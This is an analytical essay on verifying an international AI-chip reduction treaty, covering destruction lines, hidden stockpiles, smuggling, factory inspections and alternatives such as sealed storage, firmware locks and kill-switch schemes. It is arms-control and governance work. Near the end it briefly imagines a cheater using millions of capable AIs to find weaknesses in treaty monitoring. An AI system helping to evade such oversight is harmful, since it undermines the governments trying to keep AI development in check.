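| 100,000 chips | 87 days | 9 days | 21 hours |
| 440,000 chips, roughly Colossus 2 | 1 year | 38 days | 4 days |
| 15 million chips, half the world's stock | 36 years | 3.6 years | 4 months |
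| 30 million chips, the world's stock | 71 years | 7 years | 9 months |

A hundred lines is a large but ordinary industrial project. Inspectors may be harder to find than machines. Staffing four posts on one line around the clock takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week, so 100 lines would need about 1,700 inspectors, plus cover for holidays and illness. The parties could reduce travel and the risk of theft by setting up lines beside the largest data centres. Four lines at Colossus 2 could destroy the site's chips in about three months.

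Replacing the chips would cost far more than destroying them. Epoch AI prices an H100 at about $25,000, so replacing the 100,000 in the example would cost about $2.5 billion. Sixty workers and inspectors at an assumed $10,000 a month each would cost less than $2 million for the 87 days, though the machines and the building would add to this.

### How the numbers compare with earlier treaties

One chip line would get through more items a day than all the chemical weapons plants together did on average.

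| | Items destroyed or reduced | Time taken | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 2,692 missiles | 3 years | 2.5 |
| CFE Treaty, to November 1995 | 47,424 weapons | 40 months | 39 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 8.67 million munitions and containers | 26 years | About 900 |
| One chip line | 100,000 chips | 87 days | 1,152 |
| 100 chip lines | 30 million chips | 9 months | 115,200 |

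Chips look easier to destroy in this comparison because a tank weighs dozens of tonnes and a nerve agent rocket can kill the people handling it. But chips are much easier to steal because they are small, so somebody has to watch every board.

### What inspectors may see

The chips' owners would mostly be companies with trade secrets, some of them military suppliers. Baker and colleagues consider models, data and code the most important information to protect. The accelerators are unlikely to leak these, because the functional test overwrites their memory with random numbers.

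Other parts of the server are riskier. A small management computer on the motherboard may store passwords, network addresses and logs, and a separate security chip may hold the keys to encrypted disks. The owner should wipe or remove both components, along with the storage drives, before the server leaves the data centre. The test bench would then run software that both sides have examined.

The private key in each die may be the only secret that survives the disintegrator. The fuses that store it are so small that a 2-millimetre fragment could contain all of them. To recover the key, someone would have to find that fragment in hundreds of kilograms of debris and read the fuses with a microscope, which may not be feasible. Even then, the key would be of little use if the register listed it as belonging to a destroyed chip.

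Proprietary designs need more protection. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and Epoch AI notes that Meta and Microsoft have smaller programmes. A rival's engineer who saw an unreleased accelerator could learn how many memory stacks it has and how the company cools it. The host could use managed access, in which workers cover the board except for its serial number and the bench shows only a pass or a fail.

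A cover would also make cheating easier, so inspectors would need a reference chip for comparison. At the start, they could choose one working chip of that type at random from the racks and lock it away under both sides' seals. A closed machine would then compare each later chip's weight, X-ray image and speed with those of the reference chip, and show only whether they matched.

| Inspectors see | The owner may withhold |
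|---|---|
| Server cases, seals and serial numbers | Network settings and the layout of the server room |
| Public keys and test results | Software, logs and earlier workloads |
| Every board entering the machine, under a cover if the design is secret | The circuit layout of unsold designs |
| Fragments, at the site | Samples to take home |

The last row matters because a laboratory might learn about a chip's transistors and wiring from a fragment. Inspectors would sieve the debris on site and the host would keep it under joint seal until it went to a smelter.

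Some owners would be unhappy with these limits. Baker found that nuclear negotiators also had to protect commercial secrets and their industries' competitiveness, and that states still accepted the risk of letting inspectors near sensitive information. Chip owners might be harder to persuade, at least until governments take the dangers of AI as seriously as those of nuclear weapons.

### Keeping the two sides level

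Baker and colleagues warn that a state could put itself at a strategic disadvantage by showing restraint alone. It might therefore refuse to start destroying chips unless the other side did so at about the same time. The United States and China also start with very different amounts of computing capacity. Since 2022, the United States has received 72% of computing capacity and China 10%. If they hold the same shares of the 44 million H100-equivalents, the United States has about 31.7 million and China about 4.4 million.

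The three earlier treaties offer different models for cutting these stocks. The Chemical Weapons Convention required equal percentage cuts, the CFE Treaty set equal ceilings for the two alliances, and the INF Treaty set both sides' limits at zero. Each side could also destroy the same number of chips.

| Rule | United States keeps | China keeps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 31.7 million | 4.4 million | 7.2 to 1 |
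| Each destroys half | 15.8 million | 2.2 million | 7.2 to 1 |
| Each destroys 2.2 million | 29.5 million | 2.2 million | 13.4 to 1 |
| Each keeps 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 2.2 million | 1 to 1 |

China would have good reason to reject equal numbers, and the United States would probably reject equal ceilings. Equal percentages seem easiest to agree on because they preserve the existing balance, though China would be accepting its inferior position in writing.

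The parties could then split the cut into ten steps, each worth 5% of a state's original stock, and start each new step only after both had certificates for the previous one. If China finished the first step and the United States refused to, the ratio would rise from 7.2 to about 7.6. If the United States went first and China then refused, it would fall to about 6.8. Either change is too small to tempt many governments to cheat on the first step. Smaller steps would reduce the change further but would require more meetings and create more chances for delay.

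The two sides could also run their lines in parallel, with each side's inspectors reporting home daily. If one country's lines stopped, the other could stop its own the next day and lose no more than a day's chips. To finish each step at the same time, the United States would need about seven times as many lines as China, assuming similar chips.

The order in which chips go to the line also matters. One line can destroy 1,152 chips a day, whatever their power. By Epoch AI's conversion rates, that would remove about 2,900 H100-equivalents a day if the chips were Nvidia B300s, but only about 360 if they were old A100s. The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, is equivalent to 0.15 H100s. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to about 1.5 million H20s. If they all went to China, China could destroy every one and lose only about 5% of its computing capacity.

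Each step should have a quota in H100-equivalents, with a minimum share from the newest chip types. Otherwise each side would begin with its oldest chips, as armies did with their tanks under the CFE Treaty, and most of the change in breakout time would come at the end. Owners would resist because they most want to keep their newest chips.

### Who watches the machine

Rival states have the strongest reason to catch each other cheating, and can send chip engineers from their own industries. American and Soviet inspectors inspected the destruction of each other's missiles under the INF Treaty. But the same engineers would be valuable spies, and a government angry about something else could have its inspectors object to minor faults such as a loose seal.

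An international body such as the OPCW has less reason to steal secrets or invent disputes, and its reports carry weight with countries that have few chips. That matters because about 18% of the world's AI computing capacity is outside the United States and China. But such a body depends on its members for money and staff, and has limited freedom to act without their approval, as the OPCW found over Sudan.

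History doesn't settle whether an international agency or rival states should do the inspecting. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest widely used systems for verifying nuclear agreements, which include both the IAEA's inspections under its strengthened rules and the mutual inspections between Washington and Moscow. The IAEA also receives tips from national intelligence agencies, so even its inspections rely partly on rival states.

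Scher and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their agreement creates an international technical body, overseen by an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China, and also supports separate checks by both countries. A sensible division would put a rival's inspector and an international inspector on every shift of a destruction line, with the international body keeping the register and its own copy of the footage. Using both inspectors doubles the inspection staff for 100 lines to about 3,400, unless they share the four posts.

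Workers on the line could also provide evidence, since swapping boards behind the machine would probably take several accomplices. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would be relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work. Workers might find it easier to approach an international inspector than an officer from a rival power.

The parties would also need a rule for disagreements. If the rival's inspector refused to sign a certificate, the chips would stay on the register and the host would get no credit, so one inspector could block the whole programme. The inspector should have to give a reason within a day, and the international body could then review the footage and test records and decide within a week. Any disputed chips that workers have not yet shredded should stay under seal in the hall until it decides.

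## Hidden chips and new production

A state could pass every check on the destruction line and still have a warehouse full of undeclared chips. It could also buy replacements while the line was running.

### Greenblatt's proposal and the reply

Ryan Greenblatt proposes that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their AI chips once AI reaches some level of capability. This would require an accurate count of each country's chips. He acknowledges that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because both countries could keep using their chips for safety research and ordinary business. But inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing, and he thinks it is much easier to check that chips have been destroyed.

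Each side would need to know roughly how many chips the other had. Greenblatt calls this doable but not trivial, and he expects intelligence agencies to get within 5% of the true number. He doesn't think governments will start hiding chips until fairly late, so ordinary records should exist. A government that wanted a deal could also show the other side how many chips it had.

One critic replied that this was plausible, even likely, but hard to be confident about, noting that SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg differ by 50% in their estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip production. The critic doubted that intelligence agencies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years. China might also reasonably distrust American chipmakers' production records, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones.

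Estimates of Huawei's output may disagree partly because they count different things. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend accelerators for 2025, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Bloomberg's sources gave a figure of about 600,000 for the flagship 910C in 2026, roughly twice the 2025 number, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year*. That implies about 300,000 in 2025 for that model alone. Bloomberg's projections also include dies Huawei already had in stock, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

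A state could honestly declare every finished accelerator and still keep a store of loose dies, so a treaty declaration should cover dies and memory stacks too. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC. Each 910C needs two, so that would be enough for about 1.45 million accelerators, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei has probably used most of these dies by now, since SemiAnalysis expected in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that they would run out within nine months.

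### How much would survive

Suppose a state hides a share *h* of its whole stock and destroys a share *d* of the chips it has declared. The share that survives is:

h + (1 − h)(1 − d)

This can also be written as (1 − d) + hd. The first part is what the parties meant to leave, and hd is the excess. If the state hides 5% and destroys 90% of the rest, it keeps:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.10) = 0.145

If a state hides 5% of its chips and destroys 90% of those it declares, 14.5% of the chips survive instead of the intended 10%. If it destroys only half of the declared chips, 52.5% survive instead of 50%. The critic of Greenblatt's proposal simply added the hidden 5% to the intended 10% to get 15%, which is 50% more than intended. The exact excess is 45%, so the critic's conclusion holds.

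| Share of the stock that is hidden | Left after a 50% cut | Left after a 90% cut | Left after a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 1.5% | 50.8% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 14.5% | 6% |
| 15% | 57.5% | 23.5% | 15.9% |

The formula also shows how accurate the count must be. If the parties can accept a state keeping 10% more chips than agreed, hidden chips can make up at most 10% of its original stock under a 50% cut, 1.1% under a 90% cut, and 0.1% under a 99% cut.

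If an estimate of a state's chips can be off by 5%, the state could hide more than 5% of them. Say a state has a million chips and its rival's estimate is 5% too low, at 950,000. The rival knows that its estimate might instead be 5% too high, so it has to accept any declaration down to about 905,000. The state could hide 95,000 chips and, after destroying 90% of its declared chips, keep 18.6% of its original stock. This would be risky because the state might not know which way the estimate was wrong.

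The same percentage of hidden chips also matters more to the side with fewer chips. The worked example uses estimates of about 31.7 million H100-equivalents in the United States and about 4.4 million in China. If each country hid 5%, the United States would have 1.6 million hidden, more than a third of China's stock, and China would have 220,000. China would therefore want a much more accurate count of American chips than the United States would need of Chinese ones.

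### Finding data centres that are running

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the smallest reliably detectable data centre at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided that nobody is trying to conceal it. A data centre of that size draws about 10 megawatts. It usually has cooling towers or large chillers, but the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building would stand out in a satellite image.

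Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

The figure of 10,000 comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres from satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records would help, but other businesses, such as cryptocurrency mines, also use a lot of power day and night. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, some using up to 500 megawatts.

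Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state trying to conceal its data centres could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide. China could hide 5% of its AI chips in 22 sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

Production figures give another limit. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. About 1.1 million of the rest are in China, and nearly 3.4 million belong to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, the same as Greenblatt's margin, but it is a worldwide figure and a poor guide to any one country.

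Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's survey of large data centres had located only 15% of the 20.2 million. An earlier Epoch AI survey covered 10% to 20% of the computing power in GPU clusters in early 2025, and only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Intelligence agencies can see more than this, but the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that they "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring".

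### What governments could find with full access

The AI Futures Project's figure of 98.5% depends on much more cooperation. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China jointly search for every AI chip. According to Astral Codex Ten, most are in giant data centres, and investigators trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres owned by big companies, but calls this "a bit uncertain". No government has tried such a search, so both numbers are forecasts.

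The appendix on locating chips by Scher and colleagues has a timetable:

| Time after the agreement takes effect | Clusters that governments should have registered |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

For the largest sites, Scher and colleagues rely on satellites, power records and mandatory reports. Inspectors would go to these sites on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. They would also visit places that use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, in case someone had converted them into data centres.

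Finding smaller clusters would depend more on people and paperwork. Investigators would examine sales records from chipmakers and server companies, interview the technicians who install cooling equipment, and watch repair shops and the black market. Governments would offer to buy chips. They would also buy broken ones, at a lower price, to prevent secret repairs. Scher and colleagues assume that a few very large clusters hold most of the chips, so the search would cover most of the stock quickly even if it took two years to find the last small sites.

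These methods should work fairly well against companies and private owners hiding chips from their own government. A government hiding its own chips would be harder to catch because it would control the police, the records and the witnesses. Scher and colleagues rate sting operations as useless for international verification and rely more on black-market monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. In Syria, former weapons experts talked freely to the OPCW only after the government fell.

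### Chips in storage

Satellites and power records can reveal a data centre only if its computers are running. A state planning to break the agreement later could leave its hidden chips switched off, so that they gave off no heat. The accelerator boards from 100,000 H100s weigh about 50 tonnes without their heat sinks, so two or three lorries could carry them to an ordinary warehouse.

To use 100,000 hidden chips, a state would need servers, networking equipment, power and cooling, and other countries might notice it assembling these. But it could build the site in advance as an ordinary data centre, then install the chips in only a few weeks or months. Sales records and whistleblowers are therefore more important in a treaty that requires destroying chips than in one based on monitoring working data centres.

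### How dangerous the remainder would be

Kokotajlo is not very worried about a small hidden stock. In *Plan A*, China runs a secret project under a hydroelectric power station with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million. The project falls far behind because it has so little computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate by Kokotajlo's team that a country which had hidden 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

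Kokotajlo adds that people who expect a small secret project to reach superintelligence in two years should expect the big companies to do it in a few months. On that view, the companies' known chips are a more urgent danger than hidden ones.

That argument is weaker if states destroy most of the visible chips, because the secret project's share of the world's computing power would grow. Visible computing power would be 400 times that of the 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents before a cut, 40 times after a 90% cut, and only four times after a 99% cut.

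In an online discussion about dismantling the chip industry, one supporter of the idea guessed that spies would have a more than 70% chance of uncovering a secret project, and that governments frightened enough to destroy their own factories would be unlikely to start one. Hidden chips would become more useful as algorithms improve, because training an AI of a given ability would take fewer chips.

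### What smuggling cases show

American and Taiwanese prosecutors have detailed how chips disappear from sales records. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a common route in which a front company legally buys the hardware, the paperwork names a customer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people in the four cases, and two have pleaded guilty.

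EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes similar methods, including relabelling goods. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that in October 2026 federal authorities arrested a California technology company owner accused of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China. These reports may cover some of the same cases, so adding their totals could double-count shipments.

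The prosecutions probably cover a small part of the trade. At $25,000 each, $974 million would buy about 39,000 H100s, which is 6% of the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

A case in Taiwan shows why customer records may be unreliable. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Those charged include employees of Super Micro and a senior Nvidia manager, whom prosecutors called the "central figure". At eight accelerators per server, the shipment would equal about 2,600 H100-equivalents. If the charges are true, some of the people selling the chips were helping to hide where they went.

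Chips can also become hard to trace without going to China. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). If a Chinese company owned chips in Malaysia and rented them to someone else, a treaty would have to say which state must declare them. Otherwise, each state could leave the declaration to the other, as happened with the SS-23 missiles.

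Smuggled chips come from the same few factories as legal ones, so investigators could also compare each company's total output with all the chips that states had declared or destroyed. Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs up to October 2025, in addition to its Blackwells, according to Epoch AI. The difference would show how many chips were missing worldwide, but not who had them. Some would be broken chips that owners threw away before the treaty. If owners had scrapped 3% of the world's 30 million chips without keeping records, the gap would be 900,000 without any cheating.

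### Why destruction needs a check on factories

New production could add computing capacity faster than the destruction lines removed it. Ten lines would destroy 11,520 chips a day, or about 17,000 H100-equivalents at the average capacity of the chips now in use. The world has added roughly 24 million H100-equivalents since the end of 2025, or at least 66,000 a day. At that rate, the stock would keep growing by almost 50,000 a day while the ten lines ran.

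A hundred destruction lines would destroy about 170,000 H100-equivalents a day, but chip factories would replace two in every five. Once the lines stopped, factories producing at the 2026 rate could rebuild half the world's current stock in about 11 months.

Even a 1% leak from a year's output at that rate would be 240,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than China would gain by hiding 5% of its existing chips.

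Koopmanschap and Barten point out that controlling new chips would make the search for old ones easier. If no new chips could reach hidden sites, investigators would need to find only those that existed when the agreement began.

China would have much more trouble rebuilding its stock than the United States. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. A treaty that destroyed chips without limiting production would therefore favour the United States. China would probably insist on production limits before destroying any chips.

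### What inspectors would watch

Article VI of the MIRI draft would follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The inspectors would concentrate on the few steps that only a handful of companies can perform:

| Step | Main companies | What inspectors could count |
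|---|---|---|
| Making processor dies | TSMC; SMIC for Huawei | Wafers started, good dies and faulty dies |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks made and shipped |
| Joining dies and memory into packages | Mainly TSMC | Parts received and packages completed |
| Assembling servers | Several server makers | Packages received, with their keys and serial numbers |
| Making the most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Machines sold and where they are |

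The easiest way to cheat at a die factory would probably be to report good dies as faulty. A 300-millimetre wafer fits about 63 dies the size of an H100's. If 80% of them worked and the factory reported only 70%, it could divert about six dies from each wafer, or 63,000 from 10,000 wafers. Inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejects and watch workers destroy the rejects. Counting lorries at the gate, as INF inspectors did with missiles, would be little use because 1,000 dies weigh only 1.4 kilograms.

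Memory shipments provide a separate way to count accelerators. A million B300s need 8 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so if memory makers had shipped 8.4 million stacks for them, the 400,000 unaccounted for would be enough for another 50,000 accelerators. Anyone hiding production would have to falsify the records of two or more companies, often in different countries. This check would be less useful if chip designers switched to ordinary memory, which Epoch AI says Huawei is already using to make up for its shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

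A state might instead build a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is currently impossible for leading AI chips because the factories are so large and complex. They expect this to become easier if a smaller amount of computing power becomes dangerous, but a secret factory would still be easier to find than a secret data centre.

Closing the factories would be simpler to verify. Scher and colleagues mention this option but prefer to let production continue, possibly under an annual cap. This would let owners replace old chips. If chips last five years, owners would need to replace a fifth of them each year. For a world stock cut to 22 million H100-equivalents, that would be 4.4 million a year, less than a fifth of recent output.

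Scher and colleagues propose stricter rules for chipmaking equipment than for chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling the equipment would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. A factory can keep producing chips for much longer than the few years a chip is useful. These factories also make phone chips, so most of them would survive, much as some chemical weapons plants did after conversion to civilian use.

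Critics of *Plan A* have called its chip controls a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares them to the American rules for addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. The essay estimates that the controls would raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent. The comparison seems fair for registering and inspecting domestic companies, but an ordinary drug factory doesn't have to admit inspectors from a rival state.

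Most of the important factories are outside the United States and China. South Korea would have to admit inspectors to its memory plants, and Taiwan would have to admit them to TSMC. Taiwan would be unlikely to accept Chinese government inspectors, so an international body would probably have to carry out the inspections there. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member.

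## Destroying chips compared with storing or disabling them

If an agreement capped production, existing chips would become scarcer. Their owners would ask why they had to shred the chips instead of locking them in storage or letting inspectors monitor their use.

Greenblatt argues that it is easier to check that a chip is gone than that it is used only for permitted work. Inspectors also have to check a destroyed chip only once, while monitoring has to work every day for as long as the agreement lasts. If a monitoring agreement collapses, the owner still has all its chips, whereas a state that has shredded its chips has to make or buy new ones.

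One commenter on Greenblatt's proposal objected to comparing chips with nuclear warheads. Warheads beyond those needed for deterrence have no economic use except as reactor fuel, but even very old accelerators can do useful civilian work. American power stations used uranium from about 20,000 dismantled Russian warheads between 1993 and 2013, while a shredded accelerator yields little except copper and gold.

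Destroying half the world's stock of AI accelerators, about 22 million H100-equivalents, would mean losing hardware worth $550 billion at the H100's price of about $25,000. This estimate is probably too high, because newer chips cost less for the same computing capacity. Accelerators also lose value within a few years, so destroying the oldest ones would cost less, unless the agreement stopped owners from replacing them.

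### Monitoring chips in use

Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in declared facilities is currently the only feasible alternative to destroying them all, because today's chips have limited security features.

Controls built into the chips might eventually let inspectors monitor them anywhere. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that it would take two to five years to develop controls secure enough to use against competent states that might try to break them but fear getting caught. Less secure versions might take only months. Owners would then have to fit the controls to their existing chips. Scher and colleagues think this could take another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were, for a total of three to seven years.

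Monitoring at the data centre could be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds that checks on AI work in data centres appear possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in each data centre, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked to analyse the evidence without revealing secrets. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology in *Plan A* would take one to two years.

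*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes how such monitoring might work. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of the chips, and the owner commits to those records before knowing which ones inspectors will check. Inspectors then pick some at random and examine them on isolated computers, for example by rerunning the work. The design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, and it doesn't rely solely on seals or signing keys.

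If governments wanted to pause AI development next month, none of this would be ready. They could send inspectors to data centres, but to be sure that nobody was training a forbidden model, they would probably have to switch off many of the chips and then decide how to keep them off.

### Sealed storage

Inspectors could test the chips, seal them in a guarded store and return at short notice to power up a random sample. Like the inspections that Scher and Thiergart propose, this would need no new technology. The inspectors would know that the chips were present and idle, but they couldn't stop the owner from breaking the seals.

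The time this would give the other parties depends on where the chips are. If 100,000 H100s stayed in their racks with the power off, the owner could restart them within hours or days. Since 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations, 100,000 would need:

2 years × 16 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 2.8 hours

A training run a thousand times larger would take about four months. If the owner had moved the chips to a warehouse and dismantled the data centre, reinstalling them would add weeks or months. Storing the chips in another country would add more delay, but the owner would have to trust that country to return them.

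Arms control has used storage before. The CFE Treaty let each alliance keep 20,000 tanks but allowed only 16,500 of them in active units. The rest had to stay in declared storage sites.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran combined storage with destruction. Iran put thousands of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into storage under IAEA monitoring, and filled the core of its Arak reactor with concrete. The United States left the agreement in 2018. By late 2020 Iran was again enriching uranium at Natanz with IR-2m centrifuges, a type it had stored. The Arak reactor had still not started up when Israel bombed it in June 2025. Iran could have built new centrifuges if the old ones had been destroyed, but because they were in storage, it did not need to.

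Stored chips could also become more dangerous as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, 100,000 stored H100s could do training work that would take about 24 million H100s today (100,000 × 3⁵). This is one reason the MIRI draft also restricts research.

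Storage has a political advantage over immediate destruction. Chips in a warehouse earn nothing and become outdated, so an owner might object less to shredding them after three years than on the first day. The parties could seal the chips first and decide later whether to destroy them or return them with better controls.

### Removing parts

An owner can't take the memory out of an accelerator and put it back later, but the parts around the accelerators are easier to remove, especially the network cards, switches and cables that let thousands of chips work together.

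A data centre without fast links could still answer users' questions, because one server or a few can run an existing model, but training a large new model there would be extremely inefficient. Kokotajlo describes such data centres in an August 2026 interview with Lawfare. Limiting data centres in this way is the closest equivalent for chips to the CFE Treaty's conversion of tanks into bulldozers, since the owner keeps a useful machine that is much worse at the prohibited task.

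Inspectors can see that a cable or card is missing. But the owner could buy or make replacements and install them in days or weeks, so inspectors would have to keep coming back. They would also have to check that nobody had hidden a fast connection elsewhere in the building. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that the chips themselves could limit how many accelerators connect to one another. That would make it harder to restore fast connections with a new cable, but the limit would have to withstand tampering.

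### Fuses and firmware locks

Accelerators already contain fuses, tiny links that a burst of current changes permanently. A manufacturer could add one that, once blown, prevents the chip from starting. Workers could then disable thousands of chips in an afternoon without moving or shredding them.

A blown fuse disables a chip only by storing an instruction, and the billions of transistors that do the arithmetic are undamaged. A laboratory might find a way to make the chip ignore the fuse, for instance by disturbing the power supply when the chip reads it, and the same method might then work on every chip of that type. Destroying the die avoids this risk.

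A firmware lock, which is an instruction in the chip's built-in software, would be even easier to reverse. The manufacturer could release new firmware that removed it, so China would have to trust American companies not to. Chip owners would also have to install the lock, and they could choose not to update their firmware, as Scher and colleagues point out.

Nvidia tried a similar lock in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more of them for gamers. Within weeks, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit from one model. By May 2022, miners had software that bypassed it completely. An attacker with a government's resources would have much more time and equipment than the miners had.

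Inspectors would also have trouble checking a fuse or a lock. They could try to run a workload on the chip, but the workload could fail because the chip is locked or broken, or because its owner has programmed it to appear disabled.

### Chips that need permission to continue

Another kind of lock would let chips work normally as long as the other side kept giving permission. It might work like this:

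1. The manufacturer puts China's public key in every American chip, and an American one in every Chinese chip.
2. At regular intervals, each chip sends out a random number.
3. The other country signs the number together with an expiry date and sends it back as a "continue" message.
4. The chip checks the signature. If it has no valid message when the old one expires, it stops.

If chips shut down when they stopped receiving messages, owners could keep using them, and either country could shut down the other's without sending inspectors or missiles. The method is also easy to test, because inspectors could stop sending messages to a few hundred randomly chosen chips and check that they all shut down.

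A state could make locks that worked during tests and failed on a secret command. It is also hard to choose how long each message should keep the chips running. If messages last a week, a state that breaks the agreement may have a week of computing before its chips stop. If they last an hour, a broken cable could shut down hospitals and banks. Existing accelerators don't have this feature, so the parties would have to wait for on-chip controls, which Scher and colleagues expect to take years.

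| Method | What inspectors can confirm | How the owner could undo it | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use | Declared chips are there; sampled work matches the records | Expel the inspectors | Most uses |
| Sealed storage | Chips are there, idle and genuine | Break the seals | Chips that lose value each year |
| Removing fast links | Cards and cables are missing | Install new ones | Running existing models |
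| Fuse or firmware lock | Chip doesn't work when asked | Find a bypass or install new firmware | Nothing, unless the lock comes off |
| "Continue" messages | Sampled chips stop without them | Sabotage the locks in advance | Most uses |
| Destruction | Tested chips became fragments | Make or buy new chips | Scrap metal |

### Plan A and the threat of mutual destruction

The most detailed plan for keeping chips is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They move almost all existing chips to licensed data centres, which Astral Codex Ten calls "whitesites", where each side's auditors can check what the other is doing. New chips go straight from the factory to such sites. Companies have to publish what they do in training data centres,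 but ordinary customers' conversations with AI stay private.

*Plan A* argues that improving AI with more chips is safer than improving it with new algorithms, so it lets computing power keep growing. The danger is that if the agreement collapsed, both countries would have far more chips for a race than when they signed it.

Kokotajlo described one proposal, mutually assured compute destruction, to Lawfare. New data centres would have kill switches that either the United States or China could use. In case someone sabotaged the switches, the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. He expects owners to wreck their computers before letting a rival take them. Both countries would then be left with the chips they had before the deal.

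Under Greenblatt's proposal, both sides destroy chips in front of inspectors as a normal part of the agreement, whereas in *Plan A* the chips are destroyed only if the agreement fails. The threat of destruction is meant to make failure less likely.

It would also be hard to verify that the threat had been carried out. If owners wrecked their own data centres during a crisis, inspectors would probably have left already. Each government would have to decide whether the other's chips were gone, and a burnt building wouldn't show whether somebody had removed the accelerators first.

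### Davidson's objections

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares the extra chips to dry wood piled up in a city, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, to a fire outside its gates. Davidson calculates that computing power in *Plan A* grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Using an estimate he attributes to *Plan A*, that every tenfold increase makes the explosion five times faster, he concludes that it would be 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

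Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a rougher guess of a threefold speedup for each tenfold increase. The table shows how long an explosion that would otherwise take a year might last under each assumption.

| Computing power compared with the start | Five times faster per tenfold increase | Three times faster per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times (2033) | 15 days | 41 days |
| 10,000 times (2040) | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

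A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* disputes the shortest times, because some experiments take a week however many chips a company has, so research can't speed up by the same factor as computing. That seems right, but even the times in the slower column leave governments little time to react.

Davidson sees three obstacles to mutual destruction. The parties would have to detect cheating within days or less, even if the cheater used millions of capable AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. They would then have to decide to destroy the chips. Finally, they would have to carry out the destruction, also within days or less, even if the cheater had disabled the kill switches and sent troops to defend its data centres.

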